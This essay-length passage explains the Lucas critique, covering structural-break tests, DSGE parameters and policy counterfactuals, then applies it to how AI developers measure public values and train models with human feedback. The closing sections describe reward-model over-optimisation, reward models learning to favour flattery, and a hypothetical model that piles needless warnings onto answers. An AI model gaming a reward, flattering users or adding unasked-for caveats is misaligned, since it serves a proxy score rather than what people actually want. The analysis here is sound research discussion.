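In the main experiment, the correction makes the test about five times as likely to detect the break. It helps less in the bottom row, where the policy change is less drastic and the size of the errors changes less. The test also rarely detects the break in the output equation, even with 150 quarters in each period. Lubik and Surico think the policy change may have had little effect on that equation.

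Rudebusch had argued that the tests cannot be very weak, because they find breaks in the Federal Reserve's own behaviour. But in Lubik and Surico's main experiment, which used an economy where the critique holds, the standard test found the break in the interest rate equation 91 per cent of the time and missed the break in the inflation equation equally often. Economists had interpreted this combination, a break in policy but none in private behaviour, as evidence against the critique.

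The correction also changes the result for actual American data. Lubik and Surico tested equations for output, inflation and the interest rate on quarterly figures from 1960 to 2005. The standard test found no clear break in any of the three equations, but the corrected test found one in each. They date the breaks to the third quarter of 1980 for the interest rate, the second quarter of 1981 for inflation and the second quarter of 1983 for output, which is also the quarter Estrella and Fuhrer found in their search.

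The order of the dates is consistent with policy changing first and behaviour following, but something else may have changed in the same years. Many economists think the American economy became calmer after the early 1980s because the shocks were smaller. Lubik and Surico simulated that explanation too. Smaller shocks reproduced the fall in volatility but left the persistence of inflation almost unchanged, at 0.30 before and 0.33 after. When they simulated the change in policy instead, persistence fell from 0.69 to 0.29, much closer to the decline in the American data. This is good evidence that policy played a part, though they acknowledge that their results depend on the model.

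### What broke in the 1970s

Lucas's essay owed some of its influence to the breakdown of the old Phillips curve in the 1970s. Many readers took this as confirmation that governments had destroyed the curve by trying to exploit it. In *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015) recount that the Keynesian economists whose models Lucas had attacked blamed the breakdown on the rise in food and oil prices.

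Alan Blinder of Princeton University accepted that inflation had risen and that its correlation with unemployment had changed, but argued that nobody had shown the correlation changed because people had responded to more inflationary government policy. He found that the Phillips curve fitted the data again once economists added variables such as oil prices, and he saw no evidence that the effect of past inflation on current inflation had shifted. Stanley Fischer, who agreed with Lucas's theoretical point, said in 1983 that it had "triumphed without any detailed empirical support".

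In 1976 Lawrence Klein, who had built some of the leading models, showed that in one of them inflation and unemployment moved in opposite directions after a change in government spending or taxes, as on the old Phillips curve, but rose together after a rise in food or fuel prices. Otto Eckstein used another large model to rank the causes of the decade's troubles and put the energy crisis first, farm prices second and monetary policy third. He later wrote that changes in policy regime had been among the minor sources of structural change.

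Simulations like Klein's show that supply shocks could have caused high inflation and high unemployment together without any change in behaviour. But these simulations keep the parameters fixed, so they cannot show that behaviour stayed the same. Blinder's check on the effect of past inflation is more relevant because it tests for the shift that Lucas predicted, but it may have missed a break for the same reasons as other such tests.

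Supply shocks and expectations may also have worked together, as they seem to have done after the pandemic. By Taylor's estimates, the Federal Reserve of the 1960s and 1970s raised interest rates by less than inflation rose, which gave people little reason to expect it to bring inflation down. The Keynesians were probably right that food and oil prices caused much of the inflation in the 1970s, and that Lucas's followers had not tested their own explanation. The case for Lucas's mechanism is stronger for the early 1980s, because Hazell and colleagues found that most of the fall in core inflation in those years came from lower long-run expectations.

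### How much a failed search tells

Suppose an economist thinks it equally likely that a change of policy has altered the inflation equation and that it has not. The standard test then finds no break. On Lubik and Surico's figures, this happens 91 per cent of the time when there is a break and 95 per cent of the time when there is none. The economist should now put the chance of a break at

0.91 / (0.91 + 0.95) = 49 per cent

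which is almost exactly where it was before the test. With the corrected test, a failure to find a break would lower the chance to 37 per cent. With a test that finds 91 per cent of breaks, as the standard test did for the interest rate equation, it would fall to about 9 per cent. A failed search therefore means very little until someone has worked out how often the test would have succeeded.

Many failed searches for breaks are not necessarily strong evidence against the critique either. If most of the studies Ericsson and Irons point to used short samples and the same kind of test, they may all have missed breaks for the same reason. Counting them as independent results would then overstate the case against the critique.

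The failed searches put some limit on how large the breaks could have been. A change in an equation as large as the difference between Lucas's estimates for the United States and Argentina would have been hard to miss. Rudebusch's calculations also suggest that the American economy's responses to shocks would change only modestly, because spending there seems to react weakly to interest rates. A backward-looking model may therefore be good enough for a policy similar to past ones.

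The same evidence cannot justify using the model for a policy that nobody has tried. Estrella and Fuhrer warn that stability across past policy changes does not ensure stability across larger ones. Rudebusch likewise says that a model that remained stable through changes in American policy would not necessarily be suitable for analyzing rules outside that experience.

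## How economists look for relationships that survive a policy change

Many economists have responded to the Lucas critique by modelling what people want and what firms can produce, in the hope that policy does not affect either. Others consider only policy changes small enough that people go on behaving as before. A newer method combines measured responses to past policy surprises and needs few assumptions about what people want.

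### Deriving behaviour from tastes and technology

In Lucas's consumption example, policy changed how households forecast their income, but not how they valued future income or what share of their permanent income they spent. An economist who knows the two more basic facts that policy didn't change can work out how households will respond to any policy the households understand.

A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model applies this idea to a whole economy. People in the model plan ahead (dynamic), random shocks disturb their plans (stochastic), and prices, wages and interest rates adjust until the plans are consistent with each other (general equilibrium). The economist specifies what households like, what firms can produce, what stops prices from adjusting at once, and the central bank's rule. A computer then finds the best plans for households and firms. To evaluate another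 rule, the economist substitutes it, keeps tastes and technology the same, and solves the model again.

By the late 2000s the Federal Reserve Board, the European Central Bank and the central banks of Canada, Sweden and Spain were estimating such models. The models' appeal depends on the claim that their parameters for tastes and technology are "deep", meaning that policy changes don't alter them. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008) doubted this claim and tested it on American data in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*

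The most doubtful parameters describe how firms set prices. Many DSGE models use a device that the economist Guillermo Calvo proposed in 1983. Each quarter, every firm has the same chance *θ* of being unable to reconsider its price, however far other prices have moved. The average time between decisions is then 1/(1 − *θ*) quarters. In the textbook version of the model, the response of inflation to firms' costs is

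(1 − *θ*)(1 − *βθ*) / *θ*

where *β* is slightly below 1. If *θ* is 0.75, firms reconsider their prices once a year on average, and with *β* at 0.99 the response is 0.086. If *θ* is 0.5, they do so every six months and the response is 0.505, almost six times as large.

Real firms choose when to change their prices, and they have more reason to do so when inflation is 10 per cent than when it is 2 per cent, so *θ* may depend on monetary policy. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez let parameters like this one drift over 184 quarters, in a model where people know about the drift and take it into account. The estimated time between price decisions was long in the late 1950s, fell quickly in the 1960s, and began to lengthen again in the late 1970s. It tended to be shorter when inflation was rising than when it was falling. Wages also became more flexible as inflation rose in the 1970s and less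 flexible after it came down.

The estimates are imprecise, and Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez list several reasons for caution. They assumed that the typical size of the shocks never changed, so a turbulent decade could look like a change in *θ*. Their model also left out energy prices, so *θ* may have picked up some of the effect of the oil shocks. But the link with inflation is what one would expect if firms decide when to change prices. The two economists suggest modelling that decision directly, which would make the cost of changing a price the deep parameter.

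A parameter can also drift when nobody's tastes have changed. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez show this with a model economy in which people live for two periods, working in the first and living off their savings in the second. If an economist treats this population as a single household that lives forever, the estimate of the household's patience depends on the mix of young and old as well as on people's actual patience. When the birth rate changes, the household seems to become more or less patient.

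### One household in place of millions

In *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Lucas Critique*, Chang, Kim and Schorfheide (2010) examined how much this kind of simplification harms policy advice. They simulated an economy whose households differ in savings and productivity at work. The households can borrow only a limited amount, cannot insure themselves against a fall in earnings, and work either full hours or not at all. Chang and colleagues then estimated a DSGE model with one representative household, using only the simulated economy's total output, consumption and employment.

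The model fitted the simulated data very well. It fitted them better than a vector autoregression, a flexible statistical model that relates each variable to past values of all the variables. An economist who judged the model by its fit would have had no reason to distrust it.

Its parameters nevertheless changed with tax policy. One of them was the labour supply elasticity, which measures how much more people work when their pay rises temporarily by 1 per cent. Every simulated household had an elasticity of 0.4, but the estimate for the representative household was between 2.0 and 2.3. Total employment depends on how many people are close to indifferent between working and staying at home, and taxes affect that number. When Chang and colleagues cut the tax on wages from 29 to 22 per cent, employment rose from 60 to about 64 per cent of households. Fewer people were then close to indifferent,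 and the estimated elasticity fell. Estimated productivity also fell, although firms' technology was the same, because the newly employed were less productive than the average worker.

Another experiment raised transfers to households from 36 to 50 per cent of government spending. The table compares the long-run effects in the simulated economy with the predictions of the representative-household model, which kept its old parameters. The welfare figure is the permanent percentage rise in consumption that people would have valued as much as the policy.

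| Effect of higher transfers | Predicted (90 per cent interval) | Simulated economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | −3.2% to −3.0% | −5.3% |
| Output | −3.2% to −3.0% | −2.2% |
| Consumption | +1.8% to +2.0% | +3.1% |
| Welfare | +3.1% to +3.2% | +5.8% |

The model predicted the direction of every effect correctly, but the true figures were far outside its intervals, which allowed for errors in estimating the parameters but not for changes in them. The model also ranked the wage tax cut first among five policies, although the simulated households gained most from higher transfers.

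The size of the problem depended on the policy. A rise in the tax on capital left the estimated parameters almost unchanged, and the model predicted its effects better than those of the other single tax or transfer changes. Chang and colleagues also describe an experiment by Timothy Cogley and Takeshi Yagihashi, who changed the monetary policy of a simulated economy and found that some supposedly deep parameters changed too. Policy advice based on the simplified model still led to good outcomes. A change in a parameter is therefore a reason to check the model's advice, though the advice may still be good.

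The economist Leonid Hurwicz anticipated this in 1962, when he defined a structural model as one that stays the same under a particular set of changes. By his definition, the representative-household model is roughly structural for capital taxes but clearly not for transfers. Calling a parameter "deep" means little without saying which policy changes it has to stay the same under.

### What households would have to know

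Macroeconomists increasingly deal with the aggregation problem by putting many different households into their models. But this makes it harder to believe that the households have rational expectations, as Moll (2025) argues in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*.

Suppose a family is deciding whether to take out a mortgage and wants to forecast interest rates. In these models, interest rates depend on how much everyone saves, and rich and poor households save differently. A family with rational expectations would therefore forecast interest rates by forecasting the distribution of wealth across the economy. Economists call the resulting problem the "Monster equation", and they struggle to solve it even with their best computational methods. Moll thinks it implausible that ordinary families solve it.

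Chang and colleagues avoided the difficulty with a common shortcut. They assumed that households forecast from the average amount of capital in the economy and ignore the rest of the distribution. Moll finds it hard to believe that people forecast even averages and variances of wealth to forecast prices. People more likely forecast interest rates and wages directly, from past rates and wages or from rules of thumb.

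Rational expectations are hard to replace because they make people's forecasts depend on policy. A fixed forecasting formula would be easier to compute and might match surveys of what people expect, but a new policy could change the formula, as in the models that Lucas criticised. Moll therefore requires any replacement to be computable, to agree with the evidence on how people forecast, and to let people's beliefs in the model respond when the economy starts to behave differently.

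Models of learning are among the candidates. Suppose people expect inflation to equal its average over the past ten years, and the government raises inflation from 2 to 6 per cent. They expect 2.4 per cent after one year, 4 per cent after five and 6 per cent after ten. Their beliefs catch up with the policy, so the model has some protection against the critique. But the speed depends on the ten-year window, and people might well switch to a shorter one once they noticed that their forecasts were always too low. Moll recommends learning as one of several directions for research and does not claim to have the answer.

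### Policy changes that people have already considered

Lucas's examples mostly compare two permanent rules. People believe that the first rule will last for ever, and when the government replaces it, they believe the same of the second. In the 1980s Christopher Sims, and separately the economists Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon, objected that this is inconsistent. *Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) summarises the objection: the government does something that the public had thought impossible, and the public concludes that nothing of the sort will ever happen again.

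If governments change policy from time to time, sensible people expect further changes and assign probabilities to them. Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon proposed treating the policy rule as random. A new policy is then one outcome of a process that people had already taken into account, and they still allow for a return to the old one.

Lucas's example of a tax credit that comes and goes already has this form. Firms that have lived with such a credit for decades know roughly how often it returns, so its return does not change how they make decisions. An economist can look up how much equipment they bought on earlier occasions. The critique still applies if the government makes the credit permanent or starts to switch it on twice as often, because either change alters the probabilities. The argument is consistent with Lucas's logic, but it implies that many events newspapers would call a change of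 policy are movements within a regime.

### Changes too small to look like a new regime

Leeper and Zha used this idea to work out when an adviser can trust an ordinary statistical model. In their simulated economy, the money supply grows by about 3 per cent a year on average in one regime and 13 per cent in the other. People observe money growth but not the regime, and they update their beliefs using Bayes's rule. Extra money has a direct effect on output and prices, which an old equation can capture. If people suspect that the regime has changed, it also has a second effect, which is the one that concerned Lucas.

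Suppose people are 98 per cent sure that the low-growth regime is in force, and the central bank adds a shock to money growth equal to two-thirds of a typical monthly one. On Leeper and Zha's figures, the probability people give to the high-growth regime rises from 2 per cent to about 2.4 per cent, which is too small a change for anyone to alter their plans. But if the bank does the same every month for four years, people end up 96 per cent sure that the regime has changed, and the effect of their new beliefs cancels the whole direct gain in output.

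Leeper and Zha next applied the same total stimulus over just four months. People quickly became almost certain that the regime had changed, but went back to their old view when money growth fell back. After four years, the effect of changed beliefs on output was about a twentieth of what it had been with the small monthly shocks. So a small, lasting change is more likely to mislead someone using the old equation than a large, brief one.

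The result also depends on how much the regimes differ. When Leeper and Zha based the regimes on American history, with money growth of 6.4 and 9.4 per cent, even four years of steady stimulus hardly affected people's beliefs.

An adviser cannot observe beliefs, so Leeper and Zha proposed a test that uses only the statistical model:

modesty statistic = direct effect of the policy / standard deviation of such effects

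The standard deviation measures how much ordinary policy shocks move the same variable over the same period. If the statistic's absolute value is well below 2, the policy looks like normal variation within the regime, and people have little reason to revise their beliefs. Leeper and Zha call such a policy modest.

They applied the test to decisions that the Federal Reserve faced in September 1990, when its interest rate was 8.2 per cent. Holding the rate there for four years gives a statistic of −7.1 for output and 6.7 for unemployment. The Federal Reserve normally responds to the economy, so four years without a response would have been a drastic change in its behaviour. Central banks nevertheless often based their forecasts on an unchanged interest rate, which looks like a neutral assumption.

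By contrast, raising the rate to 8.7 per cent in October and 8.95 per cent for the following three months gives no statistic larger than 1.5. Compared with the path the Federal Reserve actually followed, even this modest policy raised the estimated chance of a fall in output in 1991 from 27 to 53 per cent. It also raised the estimated chance of keeping inflation below 5½ per cent in both 1992 and 1993 from 36 to 57 per cent. Policymakers could reasonably disagree about that choice, and an ordinary statistical model could help them make it.

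The test can fail in two cases. It assumes that people firmly believe in the current regime, and Leeper and Zha acknowledge that a modest change may have large effects on people who are already in doubt. A central bank could also take many modest steps in the same direction, so it has to test the whole plan. If it tested each monthly decision on its own, it would find nothing wrong with the four years of stimulus that convinced people of a new regime.

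Leeper later told the Richmond Fed that economists had done little work on which parts of a model they can still trust after an unexpected policy change. Economists can use the modesty test to check this for routine decisions. But a new policy rule is supposed to change what people expect, so the test doesn't help them choose between rules, which is the choice Lucas wanted them to study.

### Combining policy surprises

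McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, showed that economists can sometimes predict the effects of a new policy rule by measuring the effects of surprise departures from the existing one, without a full model of the economy. The economy outside the central bank must be linear, so that a surprise twice as large has twice the effect. Policy must also affect people only through the path they expect for the policy instrument, such as the interest rate. Under these conditions, economists can learn all they need to know about people's behaviour for the prediction from the measured effects of enough different surprises.

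The simplest case has one period. After some shock, such as a rise in import prices, inflation is 2 and the interest rate is 2 under the existing rule. Past data show that a policy surprise of size 1 raises the interest rate by 1 and lowers inflation by 0.5. An economist wants to know what would have happened after the same shock if the central bank had set its rate at 1.5 times inflation. The first step is to find the surprise *s* that would make the new rule hold:

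2 + *s* = 1.5 × (2 − 0.5*s*)

The solution is *s* = 0.57, which gives an interest rate of 2.57 and inflation of 1.71. McKay and Wolf show that the new rule itself would have produced the same figures, because households and firms respond to the interest rate in the same way whether the bank set it by following a new rule or by departing from the old one. The economist did not need to know people's tastes, firms' technology or even the existing rule.

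With more periods, expectations matter. Suppose that under the old rule inflation and the interest rate are both 2 this year and will both be 1 next year. The new rule must hold in both years, and people must expect this from the start. The economist therefore needs a second kind of surprise, which is news this year about next year's interest rate. Let *n* be the size of the news. Suppose that news of a one-point rise lowers inflation by 0.5 next year and also by 0.4 this year, because firms look ahead when they set prices, and that it leaves this year's interest rate alone. There are now two equations:

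next year: 1 + *n* = 1.5 × (1 − 0.5*n*)

this year: 2 + *s* = 1.5 × (2 − 0.5*s* − 0.4*n*)

The first gives *n* = 0.29, and the second then gives *s* = 0.47. Inflation is 1.65 this year and 0.86 next year.

Sims and Zha had proposed a similar method in 1995 that used only one kind of surprise. With the same figures, an economist would apply a surprise of 0.57 this year and another of 0.29 next year. The new rule would hold in both years, but people would not expect the second surprise, so the method puts this year's inflation at 1.71 instead of 1.65. The error of 0.06 is the effect of people expecting the new rule, which economists must include to meet the Lucas critique.

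### How scarce the evidence is

In general, the economist needs as many different surprises as there are periods. Quarterly predictions over five years require twenty, each leading people to expect a different path of interest rates. Nobody has such a set, because central banks do not often make random announcements about interest rates four years ahead, and American policy surprises have become smaller since 1990, as economists found when they searched for the Phillips curve.

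McKay and Wolf therefore used two well-known series of surprise changes in US interest rates. The economists Christina and David Romer had identified changes that fade fairly quickly, and Mark Gertler and Peter Karadi had identified more gradual ones. Two surprises usually can't be combined to make a new rule hold exactly in every period, so McKay and Wolf chose the combination that came closest and measured how far the rule was from holding in each quarter.

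They asked how the American economy would have responded to a shock that reduced investment. Combining the two surprises imitated several rules quite accurately, including one that targets a steady path for total spending in money terms. It did not work for a rule that holds the interest rate constant, since even in the closest combination the rate fell considerably, especially at first.

The method did well here partly because the investment shock was short-lived, so the rules required only short-lived changes in interest rates. A lasting shock would require evidence on the effects of lasting changes. McKay and Wolf also found that a central bank that cared equally about output and average inflation could hardly have improved on what the Federal Reserve did. But they could compare only the policies that two surprises can imitate, so they may have missed a better one.

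### Where structural models are still needed

The assumption that policy works only through its expected path holds in many DSGE models, including some with many different households and some in which people do not forecast rationally. It fails when people use policy to learn about the economy. Lucas's sellers, who see only their own prices, are an example. If policy becomes more erratic, economists can no longer use surprises measured under the old policy to predict how these sellers will behave. Economists who expect this kind of confusion have to model it.

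Fujiwara and Pagan (2024) raise a related objection in *Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression*. They point out that the result covers only models in which monetary policy operates through interest rates, which excludes others that may be needed to explain the data. A central bank's bond purchases, for instance, may affect spending in ways that the path of its interest rate does not reflect. McKay and Wolf's mathematics allows for several policy instruments, so an economist could treat bond purchases as a second one, but would then need to measure surprises in them too. Fujiwara and Pagan also examine a proposal to find the required responses using variables from outside the model, and report problems with it.

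The method also assumes that the public understands and believes the new rule from the first day. This is the case in which Lucas thought prediction was possible, which is one reason he preferred announced rules. If people take years to accept that the central bank has changed its rule, the economist needs a model of how they learn.

Economists also can't learn from measured surprises which outcomes are desirable. McKay and Wolf can find the policy that best serves a given goal, such as steady output and inflation, but they take the goal from elsewhere. To measure how much households lose from inflation or unemployment, an economist needs an account of what households want. Chang and colleagues' results show that a simplified account can be badly wrong.

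The effects of changing the inflation target are even harder to predict. Policy surprises show how the economy moves around its usual level of inflation, and McKay and Wolf warn that their method is unlikely to work for a policy that changes that level. A government that wants to predict the effects of permanently raising its target from 2 to 6 per cent needs a structural model. The model would have to allow firms to change their prices more often at 6 per cent inflation than at 2, but data from decades of low inflation contain little evidence of how much more often they would do so.

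## How public values are measured and used to train AI models

AI developers collect value measurements, which are surveys, votes, deliberations and comparisons that show what people want from AI, and use the results to train a new model. People answer before that model exists, so developers have to predict how people will react to it, just as a government has to predict how people will react when it raises its inflation target.

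Developers use some answers as training data. People pick the better of two responses, and the developer trains the model to produce more responses like the ones they picked. Developers use other answers to revise the written principles they train their models to follow.

### From a choice between two responses to a trained model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a headache is serious. Response A lists likely causes and explains when to see a doctor, while Response B lists only the causes. The developer shows both responses to a person, who picks one. The developer then stores the question, the responses and the choice as one item of preference data.

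Nobody can judge every response a model produces during training, so the developer first trains a reward model to predict people's choices. According to *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), reward models learn from millions of human judgments and can pick up unintended biases from them, such as favoring flattery.

The reward model gives each response a score. The usual formula for turning scores into predicted choices comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

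probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73 per cent. With equal scores it is 50 per cent, and with A ahead by 2 it is 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions best fit the recorded choices. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that the choices reveal only the gaps between scores. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the predictions unchanged, so A can score higher than B even if people think A is poor.

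In the last step, the AI model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty to keep the model close to its starting point:

training reward = score − *k* × log(new probability of the response / old probability)

If *k* is 0.1 and the new model gives a response ten times as often as the old one did, the penalty is 0.23. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

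People's choices between answers depend on what the current model wrote, and often on who was using it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon and like them. A reward model with no information about who asked may score jargon highly for everyone.

### Asking the public about principles

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written constitution that "directly shapes Claude's behavior", according to the company's *Claude's new constitution* (2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company revises this document as it learns about users' preferences and receives public feedback.

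In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, made an early attempt to let the public write principles for an AI chatbot. They invited about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Participants voted on rules or proposed their own. Because they judged rules rather than responses, they had to rely on their existing idea of a chatbot, and ChatGPT was less than a year old.

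The result was a list of 75 principles, compared with the 58 Anthropic already had (Axios, *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people*, 2023). In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues then trained one model on this public constitution and another on the constitution Anthropic used for Claude. To their knowledge, nobody had previously fine-tuned a language model on principles collected from the public.

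For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked people to rank responses and then inferred the rules behind their rankings. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 invented prompts on which opinions might differ, and ranked four responses to each. A model generated three of the responses to represent different views of the best answer, and GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models at the time, generated the fourth. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking, a newer model, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its ranking about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

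OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or as impractical. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI acknowledged that finding out definitively would require asking people about each proposed change and its effects on the model's behaviour. The exercise also relied on earlier measurements, because OpenAI had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had changed its safety training, and the GPT-4o responses no longer showed how its current models behaved.

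In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (January 2026) published about 15,000 criteria that the same participants had rated or written for 986 of the prompts. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, participants wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides. Some criteria conflicted. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid moral or religious commentary and another was to explain the Islamic context.

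Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria by having 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part before, rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. The response that met the criteria better won a little over 60 per cent of the comparisons. The researchers also scored GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 against the criteria, and both largely met them. But the participants had written their criteria in 2025 while looking at older responses, so the scores measure how well GPT-5.2 fits what people wanted then. People who have used GPT-5.2 may now want something different.

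Anthropic's exercises in 2026 were much larger. In March it published interviews with nearly 81,000 people about how they used AI, what they hoped for and what they feared. The team responsible uses its research to change Claude's behaviour, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*. The participants were in 159 countries, according to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). All of them were Claude users, so the interviews were unlikely to include people who had stopped using Claude.

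In June, Anthropic (2026) released a survey of 51,993 Americans, including people who did not use AI. Curing diseases was among the top three hopes of 48 per cent. Job losses worried 64 per cent of respondents overall, 54 per cent of those who used AI at work every day, and 70 per cent of those who never did. Less worried people may be quicker to adopt AI, so the gap does not show that using it changes people's minds. The survey covered hopes, fears and regulation more than how a model should answer, so its results are less directly usable in training. Anthropic calls the survey a baseline and plans to repeat it as models improve.

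Changing the written principles does not immediately change how models behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The new version drops most of the rules on style, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). OpenAI said that its current models did not yet fully follow the document and that it was exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

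### What people ask for and what they choose

A person's stated principles can conflict with their choices. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected both from 1,500 people in late 2023 for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants first rated how important it was for a model to be factual, creative, safe and so on. They then held conversations with a selection of 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, the participant rated the answers, and the conversation continued with the highest-rated model. Afterwards, participants rated how much each quality had mattered to their choice.

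The importance people gave a quality in the survey correlated only weakly with its importance in their choices. This may be partly because almost everyone rated factuality, fluency and helpfulness very highly, with averages between 86 and 89 out of 100, so the ratings varied little. Kirk and colleagues also mention the conversations, the models and the task design as possible causes. The result does not prove that people misreport their values, since someone can value creativity in general and have no use for it in a question about tax. But a developer who trains on stated principles may well end up with a different model from one who trains on choices.

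Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, reanalysed the short instructions that each participant wrote for an imaginary AI model. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and no other value reached a quarter. They also checked a random sample of 50 conversations. Of the 12 responses that made factual claims, 9 contained at least one error. In two cases the participant picked the response with the most errors. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show how a reward model trained on the choices of people who want true answers could learn to prefer false ones, if those people can't spot the mistakes.

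People also disagreed about some values. Of those who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57 per cent wanted it to and 33 per cent did not. A single reward model trained on everybody's choices would average the two groups' preferences.

### The loop in Lucas's terms

Two relationships describe the path from people's answers to the next model:

measured values = M(underlying values, current behaviour regime)

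next behaviour regime = T(measured values, the developer's other decisions)

The first corresponds to Lucas's θ(λ), in which people's behaviour depends on the policy rule. A developer who measures values under the current models learns M for only one behaviour regime, just as an economist with data from one policy regime knows only one point of θ(λ). The second resembles how governments chose a policy from the Phillips curve. The "other decisions" include safety policies and commercial plans, and models sometimes contribute to them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which shapes Claude's training, credits several Claude models with helping to write it.

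PRISM gives some reason to think that how models already behave affects what people ask for. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale think people probably left out qualities they wanted but took for granted. They also suggest that the many demands for accuracy may reflect frustration with false statements by models at the time, or media attention to those statements. Politeness is a partial exception, because 22 per cent asked for it although most models were already polite. If the two researchers are right, the instructions partly describe the faults of 2023 models. A developer who relied on these instructions could remove something that people valued but had not thought to mention.

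The regime also affects who answers. If a new model attracts more programmers and fewer novelists, average preferences will change even if no individual's preferences do. Economists had a similar problem with models that represent the whole population as a single household, because a change in the birth rate made that household look more or less patient.

### Three ways a measurement can fail

Suppose 73 out of 100 people preferred the headache response that explained when to see a doctor, and the developer trained the next model on this result. If users then dislike the new model's medical answers, there are at least three possible explanations.

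The new model may be producing responses that nobody judged. The reward model has learned that medical advice raises the score, so the new model might put ten lines of warnings before every answer. People would have disliked this from the start, but no one had shown it to them. If the developer repeated the original comparison, 73 people would still choose the response with the advice. This failure can occur without Lucas's mechanism, because people's preferences have not changed. It is closer to what happened in 1971, when the Bank of England could not estimate the effect of an interest-rate gap that had never changed.

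Alternatively, people's values or expectations may have changed. After a year of being told when to see a doctor, they may know the advice by heart and find it tiresome. If only 40 out of 100 would now choose the response that includes it, that response should score 0.4 points below the other, but the reward model still scores it 1 point above. In this case, the model's new behaviour has changed people's judgments, which is the mechanism Lucas described. Experiments would be needed to show how often this happens.

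People may also answer differently because they know how the developer will use their answers. Suppose ten people rate how cautious a model should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the average. Nine answer 4. The tenth wants 6, and answering honestly would make the average 4.2. Answering 10 raises it to 4.6, which is closer to 6. If the developer used the median, the result would be 4 either way, so exaggerating would achieve nothing. Someone with the same values therefore has reason to answer differently under different rules, as Lucas's firms did under different tax credits.

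The Americans who took part in 2023 knew they were helping to choose rules for a chatbot, so their answers may differ from those of people who are only rating a response for their own use. This knowledge does not make their answers false, and it may have led them to think harder about what would be good for others. Strategic answers are also a case of Goodhart's law, because the developer's use of the measurement gives people a reason to distort it.

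### Reward models under repeated training

AI researchers have studied unjudged responses most closely in work on over-optimisation, which means training a model too hard against a reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pattern, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while the responses, by people's own standards, improve for a while and then often get worse.

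An obvious remedy is to collect new judgments on the new model's responses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the current model answered 1,000 prompts twice, and a judge picked the better answer. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices and then trained the AI model against it. The judge was a large reward model used in place of people, and it stayed the same throughout. This rules out changes in values and strategic answers, so any failure must come from errors in the trained reward models.

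In the first round, the judge's scores fell sharply below zero once training had moved the model far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, the scores stayed positive at the same distance if the researchers had restarted from the original model each round. The gap between the reward model's scores and the judge's narrowed with each round. However, most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

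Training each reward model on the judgments from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the newest ones. Restarting the AI model from its original version was also much safer than continuing from the latest one. When the researchers continued from the latest version, the average score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, because the model could not recover from its earlier over-optimisation.

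The experiment used small models (410 million parameters for the AI model and 70 or 160 million for the reward models), so the figures may not carry over to commercial systems. The advice to keep all the old judgments also depends on the judge never changing. Real people's judgments from three rounds ago might describe preferences they no longer have. Lucas noted that when parameters drift, forecasters do best to give old data little weight, which is the opposite of what worked here. A developer therefore needs to know why a measurement failed before deciding what to do with the old data.

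### How quickly the models change

OpenAI had GPT-5.2 by January 2026 and GPT-5.5 by April, and its *Safety* news page lists a version of GPT-6 on 5 November. Behaviour also changed between versions, though a new version does not guarantee this. Scores on tests of traits that OpenAI considers beneficial improved substantially from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

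Measuring public values takes about as long as an AI model stays current. Anthropic finished its survey of Americans in December 2025 and published the results six months later, after GPT-5.5 had appeared. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's 2026 analysis uses answers from 2023.

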